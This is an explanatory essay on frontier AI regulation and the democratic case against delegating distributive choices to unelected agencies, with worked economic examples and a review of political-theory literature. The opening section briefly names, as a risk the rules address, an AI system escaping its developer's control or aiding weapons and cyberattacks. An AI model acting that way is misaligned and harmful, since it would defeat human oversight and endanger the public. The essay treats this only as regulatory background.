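# Winners and losers from frontier AI rules, and whether unelected bodies should choose them

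## Frontier AI rules and the bodies that make them

Frontier AI regulation is the body of law and official orders that governs developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of it is recent. The European Union's rules began to apply in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. Lawmakers wrote the rules to address rare but very large harms, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. The rules also cost money to follow, and the burden may differ between established companies and newcomers, between developers that publish their models and those that keep them private, and between countries with big data centres and those without. One argument from democratic theory is that elected politicians should decide who bears such costs, rather than leaving the decision to independent regulators or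 industry bodies.

### Models, compute and weights

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, most of which are weights. During training, the developer runs the model over a very large amount of text and other data, and software adjusts the weights after each batch to improve the model's predictions. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) similarly defines it as any model that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as today's most advanced models. The category changes as models improve, so a model at the frontier in 2023 is well behind it in 2026, though a law that uses a fixed numerical threshold may still cover that model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that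 a frontier system costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and that only five to ten US firms produce them.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, along with the chips and data centres that supply it. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, which is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, the rate chip makers use to quote speeds.

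Training compute is usually estimated with a formula. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) notes that compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. For language models, the usual rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token (a short piece of text), with two to produce a prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount of data Caputo reports for leading models in early 2025, would therefore need 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the 10^25 threshold in EU law and below the 10^26 threshold that US states use.

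The formula suits a single clean training run, but real training is messier. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include compute used to generate artificial training data, repeat work after a crash, or test techniques that turn out to add nothing. Developers also use compute after the main run. This later stage once took about 1 per cent of training compute, but by 2025 industry observers put the share at 10 to 20 per cent. Regulators have to decide how to handle such cases, and the EU has settled some of them. When a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation, the larger model's compute counts too, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on the original developer's legal role only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

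Lawmakers like to use compute as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before anyone knows what the finished model can do, and because big training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, which officials can track. But compute is a rough proxy for danger. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computing power when it responds, along with a far smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the state's governor vetoed later that month.

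Once training ends, the developer has a file of weights. It can keep the file on its own servers and sell access over the internet, which lets it refuse customers, watch for misuse and change the model later. Or it can publish the weights, which are then called open weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. Publication is hard to undo because other people keep their copies. Open weights do not always meet the EU's stricter test for "free and open-source" release. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model fails that test if its terms allow only research use or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

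### Licences, thresholds and obligations

A licence is permission that a developer must obtain from the state before training or releasing a model. Neither the EU nor any US state requires one for frontier models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which draws on a Reuters report, describes the closest proposal, a draft US Senate bill. The bill would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block models it considers unsafe. This blocking power is a little weaker than a licence because a developer could release a model without prior approval unless officials blocked it.

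A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a developer. The threshold itself imposes no obligations. Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) is presumed to match the most advanced models, though its developer may try to rebut that presumption. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a federal threshold of 10^26 FLOP for models and a separate threshold for very large data centres. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

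A safety obligation is a duty that developers must meet, but they don't need permission before releasing a model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the main obligations that the AI Act places on developers of the top tier of models. They must test their models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. Developers who fail to meet these obligations answer for it afterwards, usually by paying a fine. They can follow a code of practice that the EU's AI Office has accepted or show by other means that they comply, but the Commission warns that developers who do the latter may face more requests for information and for access to their models.

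Rules often combine the three devices. In the AI Act, the threshold determines which developers the obligations apply to. A licensing law would also need a threshold, or a substitute such as a developer's revenue or research spending, unless it required every developer to have a license.

### Who can make the rules

Voters elect the members of the US Congress and of the state legislatures in California, New York and Illinois, and can vote them out. Voters have less direct control in the EU. The AI Act needed the approval of the European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and of the Council, which is made up of national ministers. A voter who dislikes what a minister did in the Council has to wait for a national election.

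An elected president can make rules without a new statute, by issuing an executive order or using powers that older laws grant. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to make the AI company Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Voters can remove a president at the next election, but this check is weaker in a second term because the US constitution bars a third, so voters can punish only the president's party.

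An independent agency is a public body that gets its powers from the legislature but is not under the day-to-day control of elected politicians. Granting these powers is called delegation. The traditional American example is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees financial markets. The president appoints its members for fixed terms with the Senate's consent, and voters cannot remove them. No such agency governs frontier AI in the United States, though Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create an expert one.

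The bodies that legislatures have set up or proposed so far are closer to elected politicians. New York's law gives rule-making power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give that power to an under secretary appointed by the Secretary of Commerce. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, describes the power as narrow. The under secretary would write minimum requirements for developers' safety plans and license the auditors who check them, but would not license the models. The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission. Voters don't elect the commissioners, but the European Parliament can dismiss all of them at once by a two-thirds vote. Officials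 can therefore be two or three steps removed from an election and still be partly accountable to voters.

A self-regulatory organisation is a private body, run or funded by an industry, that sets and enforces rules for its members. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version of it in 2026. Voters have no say over who runs such a body, though they may have some influence over the public agency that oversees it, which is the Securities and Exchange Commission in the stockbrokers' case.

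Voters have even less direct control over international bodies, because governments choose the delegates and voters can only help to replace the government. In early 2025 Caputo thought that talks at the United Nations, the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and a series of AI summits could lead to a global framework. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that EU officials were considering a global deal on AI by late November 2026. No international body can yet fine an AI developer or order it to withdraw a model.

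### Binding rules in December 2026

In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission's AI Office sent developers their first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Three US states have frontier laws, all built on safety obligations. California's has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, by which date large developers must register with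 the state, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law takes effect on the same day, but its heaviest duties, a published safety framework and a yearly outside audit, do not apply until 2028, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress has passed no frontier statute, and a June 2026 executive order provides only for developers to share models voluntarily before release.

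The American rules may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome" national standard, according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Congress has been less sure about overriding state laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a ten-year freeze on them. Less than a year later two House members, one from each party, published a draft that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to committee. The Senate draft with the blocking power would also override state AI laws. The EU has postponed its separate rules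 for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but that delay does not directly affect enforcement against general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### The argument against delegation

A distributive choice is a decision that determines which groups gain and which lose, when another workable decision would have distributed the gains and losses differently. Setting income tax rates is a standard example.

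1. Bodies that voters can remove should make large distributive choices.
2. Frontier AI rules involve such choices.
3. So legislatures should not delegate those choices to bodies insulated from voters.

Step 1 is a principle about who has the right to decide, and it would hold even if an unelected expert were likely to decide well. Step 2 is about the rules themselves, and testing it means comparing who loses under different versions of a rule. The conclusion covers only the choices described in step 2, so an agency could still decide how to run a safety test, for example, if that decision had little effect on who gains or loses. As worded, step 1 also allows an elected president to make those choices. The New York office and the EU's AI Office are hard to classify because elected politicians control them only indirectly.

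People who oppose delegation often also claim that it raises the risk of capture, in which rules or their enforcement are steered towards the interests of the regulated industry, or some part of it, and away from the public's. This is a prediction about how institutions behave, so experience in other industries is relevant to it in a way that it isn't to step 1. The claim holds only if companies can steer an agency or industry body more easily than the legislature that would otherwise decide. Someone could accept the numbered argument and doubt this claim, or see nothing wrong with delegation in principle and still fear that AI companies would capture the regulator.

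## When a rule counts as a choice about who gains and who pays

Almost every rule burdens someone. A speed limit makes drivers' trips longer, and food inspections cost restaurants money. If any burden made a rule a distributive choice, step 2 of the argument against delegation would be true of all regulation, and unelected bodies could decide almost nothing. The definition is narrower because it depends on what else the rule-maker could have done.

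An agency faces a distributive choice when it has several workable options that differ in how much each affected group would gain or lose. An option is workable if it is legal, affordable and good enough to meet the goal that the legislature set. If only one option is workable, or if each group would gain or lose the same amount under all of them, the agency has no distributive choice to make, even though the rule may have losers. The legislature made that choice earlier, when it decided that there should be a rule.

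### Majone's line between regulation and redistribution

Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied the growth of independent agencies in Europe, proposed a simpler way to decide what legislatures may delegate. *From the Positive to the Regulatory State* (Majone, 1997) distinguishes redistribution from regulation that corrects a market failure. Redistribution moves resources from one group, region or country to another, so one side gains what the other loses. A market fails when free exchange leaves possible gains unrealised, for example because one company has a monopoly, a factory's pollution harms people who have no say in its business, or buyers lack information. Correcting a market failure can benefit everyone, provided the regulator finds the right solution.

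Majone concludes that legislatures may hand the correction of market failures to "non-majoritarian" bodies, which are public bodies that don't answer directly to voters or their representatives, such as central banks, competition authorities and courts. In his view, decisions that involve significant redistribution must stay with elected officials or with administrators directly responsible to them.

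One of Majone's reasons comes from the logic of voting. If redistribution needed everyone's consent, the people who stood to lose would veto it, so a democracy can settle such matters only by majority vote. A measure that benefits everyone could in principle pass unanimously. Since millions of voters will never all agree in practice, Majone treats an expert agency as the next best way to find the solution that everyone would have had reason to accept.

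Another reason to delegate is credibility, which Majone (1998), in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems*, considers probably the main reason today. Elected politicians cannot bind their successors, and an approaching election tempts them to break their own promises. Once a water company has laid its pipes, it cannot move them, so a government could win votes by forcing its prices below cost. A company that expects this will invest too little. Some economic historians use this problem to explain why nearly thirty US states created utility commissions between 1907 and 1922, taking the power to regulate utilities away from cities. An agency that doesn't face elections can make a more believable promise. But that insulation is harder to defend when the dispute is about redistribution, because the losers can't vote to reverse the decision.

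Majone also argues that the public can judge an agency by its results if its goal is narrow and clear. People can compare inflation with a central bank's target, for example, but they have no similar way to check whether farmers deserved more money and taxpayers less.

Majone used these arguments to defend the European Union against the charge that it had a "democratic deficit", meaning that voters had too little control over it. He thought that most of what the EU did was regulation, and that an elected majority would bend the rules towards its own supporters. He later became much less confident. In *From Regulatory State to a Democratic Default*, written during the euro crisis, he argues that the European Commission had taken on so many tasks that the public could no longer easily judge its performance, and that nobody could still present European integration as a gain for all.

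### Two kinds of efficiency

Majone's argument relies on the idea that a regulator can make society better off without taking sides. Economists have two standards for "better off". A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A Kaldor-Hicks improvement gives the winners enough that they could compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay. If all gains and losses are in money and compensation costs nothing to arrange, a change is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement when total gains exceed total losses.

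In a hypothetical example, large and small tanneries pollute a river upstream of a town, and a regulator is considering three rules. Rule A makes the tanneries build a shared treatment plant, which costs them less than treating their waste separately. Rule B makes every tannery install the same expensive filter, which is hardest on the small ones. Rule C sets stricter limits for larger tanneries. The table gives each group's gain or loss in millions of euros a year, compared with having no rule.

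| Rule | Large tanneries | Small tanneries | Residents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shared plant | +1 | +1 | +8 | +10 |
| B: same filter for all | −2 | −6 | +20 | +12 |
| C: stricter limits for large tanneries | −6 | −2 | +20 | +12 |

Rule A is a Pareto improvement, while rules B and C are only Kaldor-Hicks improvements. Under either B or C, the tanneries lose €8 million and the residents gain €20 million, so the residents could compensate the tanneries in full and still be €12 million ahead. That would be a Pareto improvement, and would leave the residents better off than rule A does. Without compensation, rule B leaves the small tanneries €6 million a year worse off.

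Cost-benefit analysis normally applies the Kaldor-Hicks standard, since officials add up the gains and losses and look for a positive total. President Reagan required such a test for major US regulations in 1981. B and C both do better than A on this test, but their totals are equal, so somebody still has to decide whether the large tanneries or the small ones will bear most of the cost.

Majone's argument has a gap between the two standards. His point about unanimity works for rule A, which nobody has a reason to veto, but not for rule B, which the small tanneries would certainly veto unless someone compensated them. Yet the philosopher Jean-Fabien Spitz quotes a later text in which Majone says that regulators owe their legitimacy partly to a commitment to "the maximization of aggregate welfare", and rule B meets that standard. Compensation would close the gap, and Spitz (2023), in *On the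 concept of a non-electoral democracy*, says Majone holds that people whom a rule must hurt can and should be compensated. But regulators that can write rules often can't tax the winners and pay the losers. The EU was a clear case when Majone was writing in the 1990s, because its budget was under 1.3 per cent of the Union's economic output and more than half of it was already committed.

### The objection that regulation has losers too

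The political scientists Follesdal and Hix (2006) agree with Majone that a legislature may delegate a policy that reliably leaves nobody worse off and has only one correct solution, but they doubt that much regulation fits this description. Opening a national market to foreign competition hurts companies that used to have it to themselves. Limits on factory emissions cost producers money, while equal rights for part-time staff benefit some workers. Some of these regulations correct market failures, but they all still have winners and losers.

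Follesdal and Hix therefore replace Majone's two categories with a scale. Technical standards for consumer products and court rulings on property are at the efficient end. Interest rates and competition policy come next, followed by most EU market rules, which mix shared gains with transfers. Spending programmes such as farm subsidies are at the redistributive end. Follesdal and Hix write in a heading that most EU policies are redistributive, but in the text they claim only that "many" regulatory policies have identifiable winners and losers. The weaker claim is enough for their purpose, because if two environmental rules can be at different points on the scale, a legislature can't tell whether it may delegate a rule just from knowing that it is environmental regulation.

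Their condition that there be only one correct solution matters even when a rule has no losers. Suppose the regulator could charge differently for the shared treatment plant, so that the large tanneries broke even and the small ones gained €2 million. Both versions of rule A would be Pareto improvements, since nobody would lose compared with having no rule. But the large tanneries would prefer one version and the small tanneries the other, so their interests would conflict over the choice just as they would over a tax bill.

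Follesdal and Hix think voters should be able to hear the case for each option when a choice determines who gains and who loses, and to vote out politicians who chose wrongly. They would still leave food safety and competition policy to independent bodies, so their objection narrows what legislatures may delegate but doesn't rule out delegation.

### Majone's reply

Majone had partly answered this objection nine years earlier. He wrote that all public policies have redistributive consequences, but that a regulator should treat them as constraints, not objectives. On this view, a regulator may clean up the river knowing that some tanneries will lose money, but may not pick a rule to help the large ones. If the redistribution is significant, elected officials should decide.

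Majone also wanted elected politicians to be able to step in when an agency's decision had serious effects outside its own field, such as an environmental measure that would eliminate many jobs. He thought they should do so openly and accept some political damage. In Germany, for example, the economics minister could allow a merger that the Federal Cartel Office had blocked, but rarely did so and first had to get the opinion of another independent body, the Monopoly Commission.

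This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a single loser makes a decision political. It also means that Majone's line depends on the size of the transfer and the regulator's purpose as well as the subject. Size is a more useful guide than purpose, because rule B costs the small tanneries the same whether the regulator picks it for its simplicity or to drive them out of business. If distribution is to be a constraint, someone has to set it. A legislature could say that neither group of tanneries may lose more than €4 million a year, which would rule out both B and C and push the regulator towards a mixture. If the statute sets no limit, the regulator has to decide how much loss is acceptable for each group, which is itself a distributive choice.

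### Four tests

Four questions do the job better than sorting rules by subject:

1. How large is the transfer?
2. Would another rule give similar protection with different losers?
3. Are the losers compensated?
4. How much does the statute leave open?

The question about size comes from Majone's word "significant", which he doesn't define. It makes sense to look at the loss per person or per business, as a share of income, as well as the total, because €8 million spread over a million households is barely noticeable, while the same sum could close a dozen small tanneries. There is no natural cut-off, but a legislature could choose one in advance, for instance by requiring its own approval for any rule that costs a group more than a set amount.

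The question about alternatives follows from the definition of a distributive choice and from Follesdal and Hix's point about unique solutions. It is often the hardest to answer, because people who dislike a rule will say that another would protect the public just as well, and people who benefit from it will disagree. Experts can estimate how much protection each option gives, but they have no special authority to say how much extra risk is worth accepting to spare a particular group.

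Compensation counts only if the losers receive it, so it isn't enough to show that the winners could afford to pay the small tanneries. Compensation need not be cash, since a longer deadline or free technical help also reduces a loss. If the money comes from general taxation, though, taxpayers bear the cost, and an elected body would normally have to approve the spending.

The wording of the statute determines who makes the choice. If it specifies rule C, the legislature has decided that large tanneries should pay more, and the agency only carries out that decision. If it requires the agency to keep the river "reasonably clean", the agency decides both how clean the river should be and who pays for it.

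The case for an elected decision is strongest when the transfer is large, another workable rule would hurt different people, nobody compensates the losers and the statute leaves the matter open. It is weaker when only some of these conditions hold, and even all four together don't prove that politicians should take over all of an agency's work. In *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy*, Dietsch (2019) considers a ban on independent agencies making distributional trade-offs, which also appears among the criteria for delegation proposed by Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. Monetary policy has large distributive effects, so a strict ban would end the independence of central banks. Dietsch thinks this would be as bad as leaving those effects unchecked, and looks for arrangements that would avoid both.

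### The tests on three examples

Suppose an agency checks milk for a toxin. The statute sets the maximum level, and the agency has to choose between two equally accurate laboratory methods, one costing €20 per sample and the other €25. If dairies send in 10,000 samples a year, the difference is €50,000 across the whole industry. Whichever method the agency chooses, the other method's equipment suppliers lose out and receive no compensation. But the sums are tiny and the legislature has already decided how safe milk must be, so the agency can choose. The answer could change if the cheaper method needed a €200,000 machine that only large dairies owned, or if the methods made different mistakes, because wrongly rejecting more good milk costs farmers money and missing more of the toxin puts consumers at risk.

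Moving a size threshold is more serious. Frontier AI laws use thresholds based on compute, but many ordinary laws use the number of employees. Suppose every company with at least 250 employees must buy a yearly safety audit for €100,000, and the regulator wants to lower the threshold to 50. If that brings in 1,500 more companies, together they will pay €150 million a year. The audit costs 1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of €10 million, but only 0.01 per cent for one with €1 billion. The larger company may even benefit if the cost holds back its smaller competitors.

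The regulator might be able to get similar protection by leaving the threshold alone and auditing large companies more thoroughly, or by auditing smaller companies only if they do dangerous work. Whether the protection would be similar depends on where accidents happen, which is a question for experts. If it would be, the regulator is choosing between small and large companies. Subsidised audits would reduce the burden on small companies. Who makes the choice depends mostly on the wording of the statute. A law that fixes the threshold at 250 keeps the choice with the legislature, while one that covers companies "of significant size" gives it to the regulator. A legislature could also let the regulator move the threshold within a stated range.

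Handing out a fixed number of permits is the clearest distributive choice of the three. Suppose 100 boats want to fish in a bay with enough fish for only 60. Each permit is worth €50,000 a year, so the 60 permits are worth €3 million a year. The agency could give them to the boats that caught the most in the past, hold a lottery or auction them. If the 60 boats face the same catch limits in each case, all three methods protect the fish equally well. Allocating permits by past catch favours established boats over newcomers, while a lottery gives every boat the same chance. In a competitive auction, boats would bid close to what a permit is worth, so most of the €3 million would go to the treasury. The government could then use €2 million to pay €50,000 to each of the 40 boats without permits.

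Biologists can estimate how many boats the bay can support, although a lower number would also favour future fishers over present ones. Their knowledge of fish doesn't help them decide who should get the permits. If the statute requires an auction, the agency only has to run it properly, but if it tells the agency to allocate permits "fairly", unelected officials decide who receives €3 million a year.

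## Why large distributive choices are said to belong to elected bodies

Many democracies let an independent central bank set interest rates but leave taxes to politicians. Step 1 of the argument against delegation would explain the difference. Taxes determine who pays for the government, so politicians, whom voters can remove, should set them. But interest rates also make some people richer and others poorer, and a practice can be common for bad reasons. The principle therefore needs a defence that doesn't rest on common practice. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, has written one of the most detailed.

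### Tucker's criteria

In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2018) asks when a legislature may delegate to an independent agency. He counts an agency as independent only if its leaders have secure jobs, control over their policy tools and a budget that politicians don't approve every year. The Federal Reserve meets this definition, but the SEC doesn't, because Congress votes on its budget annually. Even when an agency is fully independent, politicians set its goal and officials choose only how to reach it.

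Tucker doesn't think that expertise justifies this much insulation. Officials need expertise, but experts could publish their advice and let a minister decide. Keeping the minister out must have some other benefit, which Tucker, like Majone, thinks is credibility. A government may promise stable prices and then cut interest rates before an election to create jobs. If businesses and workers expect this, they will raise prices and demand higher wages in advance, so inflation rises without a lasting gain in employment. A central banker whose reputation depends on stable prices has more reason to keep the promise.

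Credibility alone would justify too much delegation, since politicians are tempted to break promises in every area of government. Tucker therefore adds other conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints in full. He would allow a legislature to delegate to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

1. the legislature can specify the goal;
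2. public preferences are fairly stable and the problem is a major one;
3. politicians can't credibly commit to a settled policy themselves;
4. the policy tools are likely to work, and outside experts can assess them;
5. the agency won't have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or shift much political power from one group to another;
6. the legislature can oversee the agency and judge whether the policy is working;
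7. society can give officials enough prestige for doing the job well that they want to stick to the goal.

The fifth condition is a version of step 1 that applies only to fully independent agencies. Tucker gives tax and social security as examples of what it rules out. The conditions about goals and preferences often lead to the same result, because an agency can't keep a promise that society hasn't agreed on. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker observes that nobody seriously campaigns for high inflation or more financial crises, whereas Americans are deeply divided over environmental policy. If a statute lists several vague goals, the agency has to rank them, and the ranking may determine who gains. Tucker wants legislatures to rank them instead, so that the agency pursues the second goal only as far as the first allows.

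The philosopher Jens van 't Klooster, in a review of *Unelected Power* (2019), counts between 17 and more than 40 conditions in Tucker's scheme, depending on how one divides them. He doubts that every one is necessary. Even if meeting them all would make an agency legitimate, it doesn't follow that failing one would make it illegitimate. The ban on agencies making big distributional choices therefore needs a separate argument. In The Regulatory Review, Tucker appeals partly to instinct, writing that citizens already know they don't want independent agencies to make such choices, but even if that is true, it doesn't explain why they are right.

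### Blinder's tax authority

The economist Alan Blinder questioned that instinct two decades earlier, just after a year and a half as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, where he often defended its independence. *Is Government Too Political?* (Blinder, 1997) describes his growing suspicion that the same defence applied to tax policy. Both fields raise hard technical questions, and in both the costs of a good decision often arrive years before the benefits, which makes the decision difficult for a politician who faces an election in between.

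Blinder sketches an independent federal tax authority, "without necessarily advocating" the idea. The president would appoint its leaders for fixed terms, and they would have to explain their decisions in detail and publish the supporting material. Congress would decide whether to tax income or consumption, whether to encourage activities such as saving and home ownership, and how to distribute the burden. It could then give the authority limited powers to fill in the details, or have it design the entire tax code, which Congress would accept or reject in a single vote. Blinder thinks this might make politicians more accountable, because they would have to state goals they now leave implicit in a mass of inconsistent provisions.

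Blinder and Tucker therefore agree that elected politicians should set the basic distributional goals. But much of the distribution would still depend on the details. If Congress required the richest fifth of households to pay 60 per cent of all income tax, the authority could still choose whether to raise the rate on wages or on investment profits, and that choice would move money between surgeons and shareholders within that fifth. Blinder sees a case for leaving tax details to experts, because the details affect identifiable groups and lobbying does the most damage there. But he also recognises that deciding which groups should win or lose depends heavily on value judgments, which experts should not make for the public. He calls this "a genuine dilemma" and doesn't claim to have solved it.

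In later work quoted in the 2018 book review *Unheard Nerds*, Blinder says an issue suits experts if it is complex, has long-term effects and involves "the apportionment of pain", but not if value judgments are central. The pain criterion seems to contradict step 1, which says only politicians should decide who bears large losses. Blinder's best example is the closure of American military bases. Congress could not agree on which bases to close, so it asked a nonpartisan commission, working with Pentagon experts, to draw up a list. Congress kept only the right to accept or reject the entire list.

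The example is compatible with step 1, because elected politicians still made the final decision and voters could punish them for it. It also shows that a legislature can approve a distributive choice without designing it. A yes-or-no vote gives a legislature real control if it can tolerate the result of voting no. But if rejecting a tax code left the government unable to collect any tax, Congress would have to accept almost anything the authority proposed.

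### Consent, removal and compensation

One reason for step 1 is that a government shouldn't take people's money without their representatives' consent. Tucker (2022), in *Fiscal, Monetary and Macroprudential Regimes*, uses this principle to defend independent central banks. Unexpected inflation works like a tax because it reduces the value of people's cash and of the government's debts to them. In a constitutional democracy an assembly has to approve taxes, so Tucker thinks prime ministers and finance ministers are the last people who should control the money supply. The principle is therefore a reason to give large distributive choices to legislatures rather than elected executives, even though voters can remove both. A defender of step 1 who relies on it can't let a president make those choices alone.

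A legislature can also give its consent in advance. Blinder points out that Congress voted to limit its own power over money, and that it can take the power back whenever it likes. But it can be hard to tell what a legislature has consented to. One that tells an agency to keep inflation at 2 per cent has approved a fairly definite policy, but one that asks only for a "fair" allocation of fishing permits has not.

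Another reason is that voters can remove elected decision-makers. Tucker argues that elections let people separate their opinion of the current government from their opinion of the system. After a policy fails, they can vote out the politicians responsible and remain loyal to democracy. They can't vote out central bankers or regulators, so repeated failures may erode their trust in government as a whole. This reason applies to presidents as well as legislatures. But elections are a crude way to punish one bad decision, since each voter judges a candidate's record on hundreds of issues. The threat of removal also protects small groups less than large ones, because a group such as the owners of a dozen small tanneries has too few votes to unseat a government that treats it badly.

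Legislatures can also bargain. Unlike most regulators, they can tax the winners from a new rule to compensate the losers, or make up for a loss in one law with a gain in another. This practical advantage counts for little if the legislature never uses it. Bargaining can also go wrong. According to Blinder, Congress has often agreed to vote on trade deals without amending them, because interest groups would otherwise undo each deal piece by piece. In such cases, a legislature may get a better result by giving up some of its power to bargain.

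### Splitting the cake

The economists Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini asked whether voters themselves would want politicians to divide money. Alesina and Tabellini (2007), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, use a mathematical model with two self-interested characters. A politician wants to win the next election, while an unelected official wants to look talented to colleagues and future employers. Whichever of them is in charge produces a "cake" whose size, *y*, is the sum of talent, θ, and effort, *a*:

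*y* = θ + *a*

The person in charge dislikes effort and chooses how hard to work before finding out how talented they are. Other people see only the total amount to be divided, which the person in charge then splits among three voters.

The politician needs two votes out of three, so two voters get half the cake each and the third gets nothing. The official needs no votes and divides the cake arbitrarily unless the constitution says to divide it equally. Alesina and Tabellini call an official who obeys that instruction "fair".

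Suppose the cake is worth 90 units and the arbitrary official gives everything to one voter. Voters compare the arrangements before they know which of the three people they will be, a position philosophers call a veil of ignorance. They get 30 units on average under each arrangement, but most people would rather have 30 for certain than a one-in-three chance of 90. Economists often represent this dislike of risk by taking the square root of each amount, which makes every extra unit worth less than the last.

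| Who divides the cake | Shares | Average share | Average value to a voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair official | 30, 30, 30 | 30 | √30 ≈ 5.5 |
| Politician | 45, 45, 0 | 30 | ⅔ × √45 ≈ 4.5 |
| Arbitrary official | 90, 0, 0 | 30 | ⅓ × √90 ≈ 3.2 |

Voters would choose the fair official first, the politician second and the arbitrary official last. If they didn't know which kind of official they would get, they would prefer an official to the politician as long as the chance of a fair one was above about 57 per cent. The arbitrary official comes last because the example uses an extreme case, in which that official strongly favours someone. An official who picked a division at random, with every possible division equally likely, would give voters an average value of about 5.1, which is better than the politician's 4.5.

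The politician also has less reason to work hard. Suppose voters expect a challenger to produce 90 units but have no idea whom the challenger would favour, so each voter expects 30 units on average. The incumbent's two supporters expect to keep getting half the cake each, so they will vote for the incumbent if half the cake is at least 30 units. The incumbent can therefore win by producing 60, although an average politician produces 90. If the incumbent had to share the cake equally, he or she would have to produce 90 to give each voter 30.

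To see why this reduces effort, suppose differences in talent make the cake vary around 90 in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20. An incumbent who needs 90 units to win has a 50 per cent chance, and one more unit of effort raises it by about two percentage points. An incumbent who needs only 60 has about a 93 per cent chance, and one more unit of effort raises it by only about two-thirds of a point. In the full model, voters anticipate the lower effort and expect less of the challenger too, but the incumbent keeps the advantage. The official's incentive doesn't change, because colleagues judge talent by the size of the whole cake, however the official divides it.

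Voters who care only about the average amount prefer the official in this model, because the cake is bigger. Voters who dislike risk have an additional reason to prefer a fair official. If the official is arbitrary, they have to weigh the bigger cake against the risk of getting nothing, and Alesina and Tabellini conclude that the politician may be the better choice. Their earlier draft, *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2003), was more favourable to politicians, and its abstract lists conflicts over redistribution between large groups of voters among the reasons to prefer them.

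Controlling redistribution helps politicians win elections with less work, so politicians who write a constitution would never choose to give it away. This weakens any argument for step 1 that relies on common practice, since politicians everywhere may control taxes only because they want to.

Alesina and Tabellini also offer evidence from India, where two commissions distributed money among the states. The Finance Commission was independent and followed criteria set in advance, such as relative poverty. The Planning Commission included politicians and members of the government. The economist Stuti Khemani found that the independent commission's payments better matched the aim of fairness between states. The comparison covers only two bodies in one country, and the independent one had criteria to follow. It therefore supports the view that independent officials can distribute money fairly,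 but it doesn't show what they would do without such criteria.

### Limits of the model

Alesina and Tabellini make fairness easy to define, because the three voters in their model are identical and equal shares seem the obvious solution. Real groups, such as established and new fishing crews competing for permits, disagree about what they deserve, and they aren't behind a veil of ignorance. Somebody has to decide what fairness requires before an official can apply it, and in practice that job would often fall to a legislature. The model therefore supports letting officials carry out a distributional rule more than it supports letting them choose one, which is close to the view Tucker and Blinder share.

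The model gives the official no reason to obey the instruction. The official's reputation depends on the size of the cake, and colleagues don't care how it is divided. Alesina and Tabellini compare an official who follows the instruction with one who has none. A real legislature would need some way to check compliance, such as audits, published data or a right for the losers to go to court.

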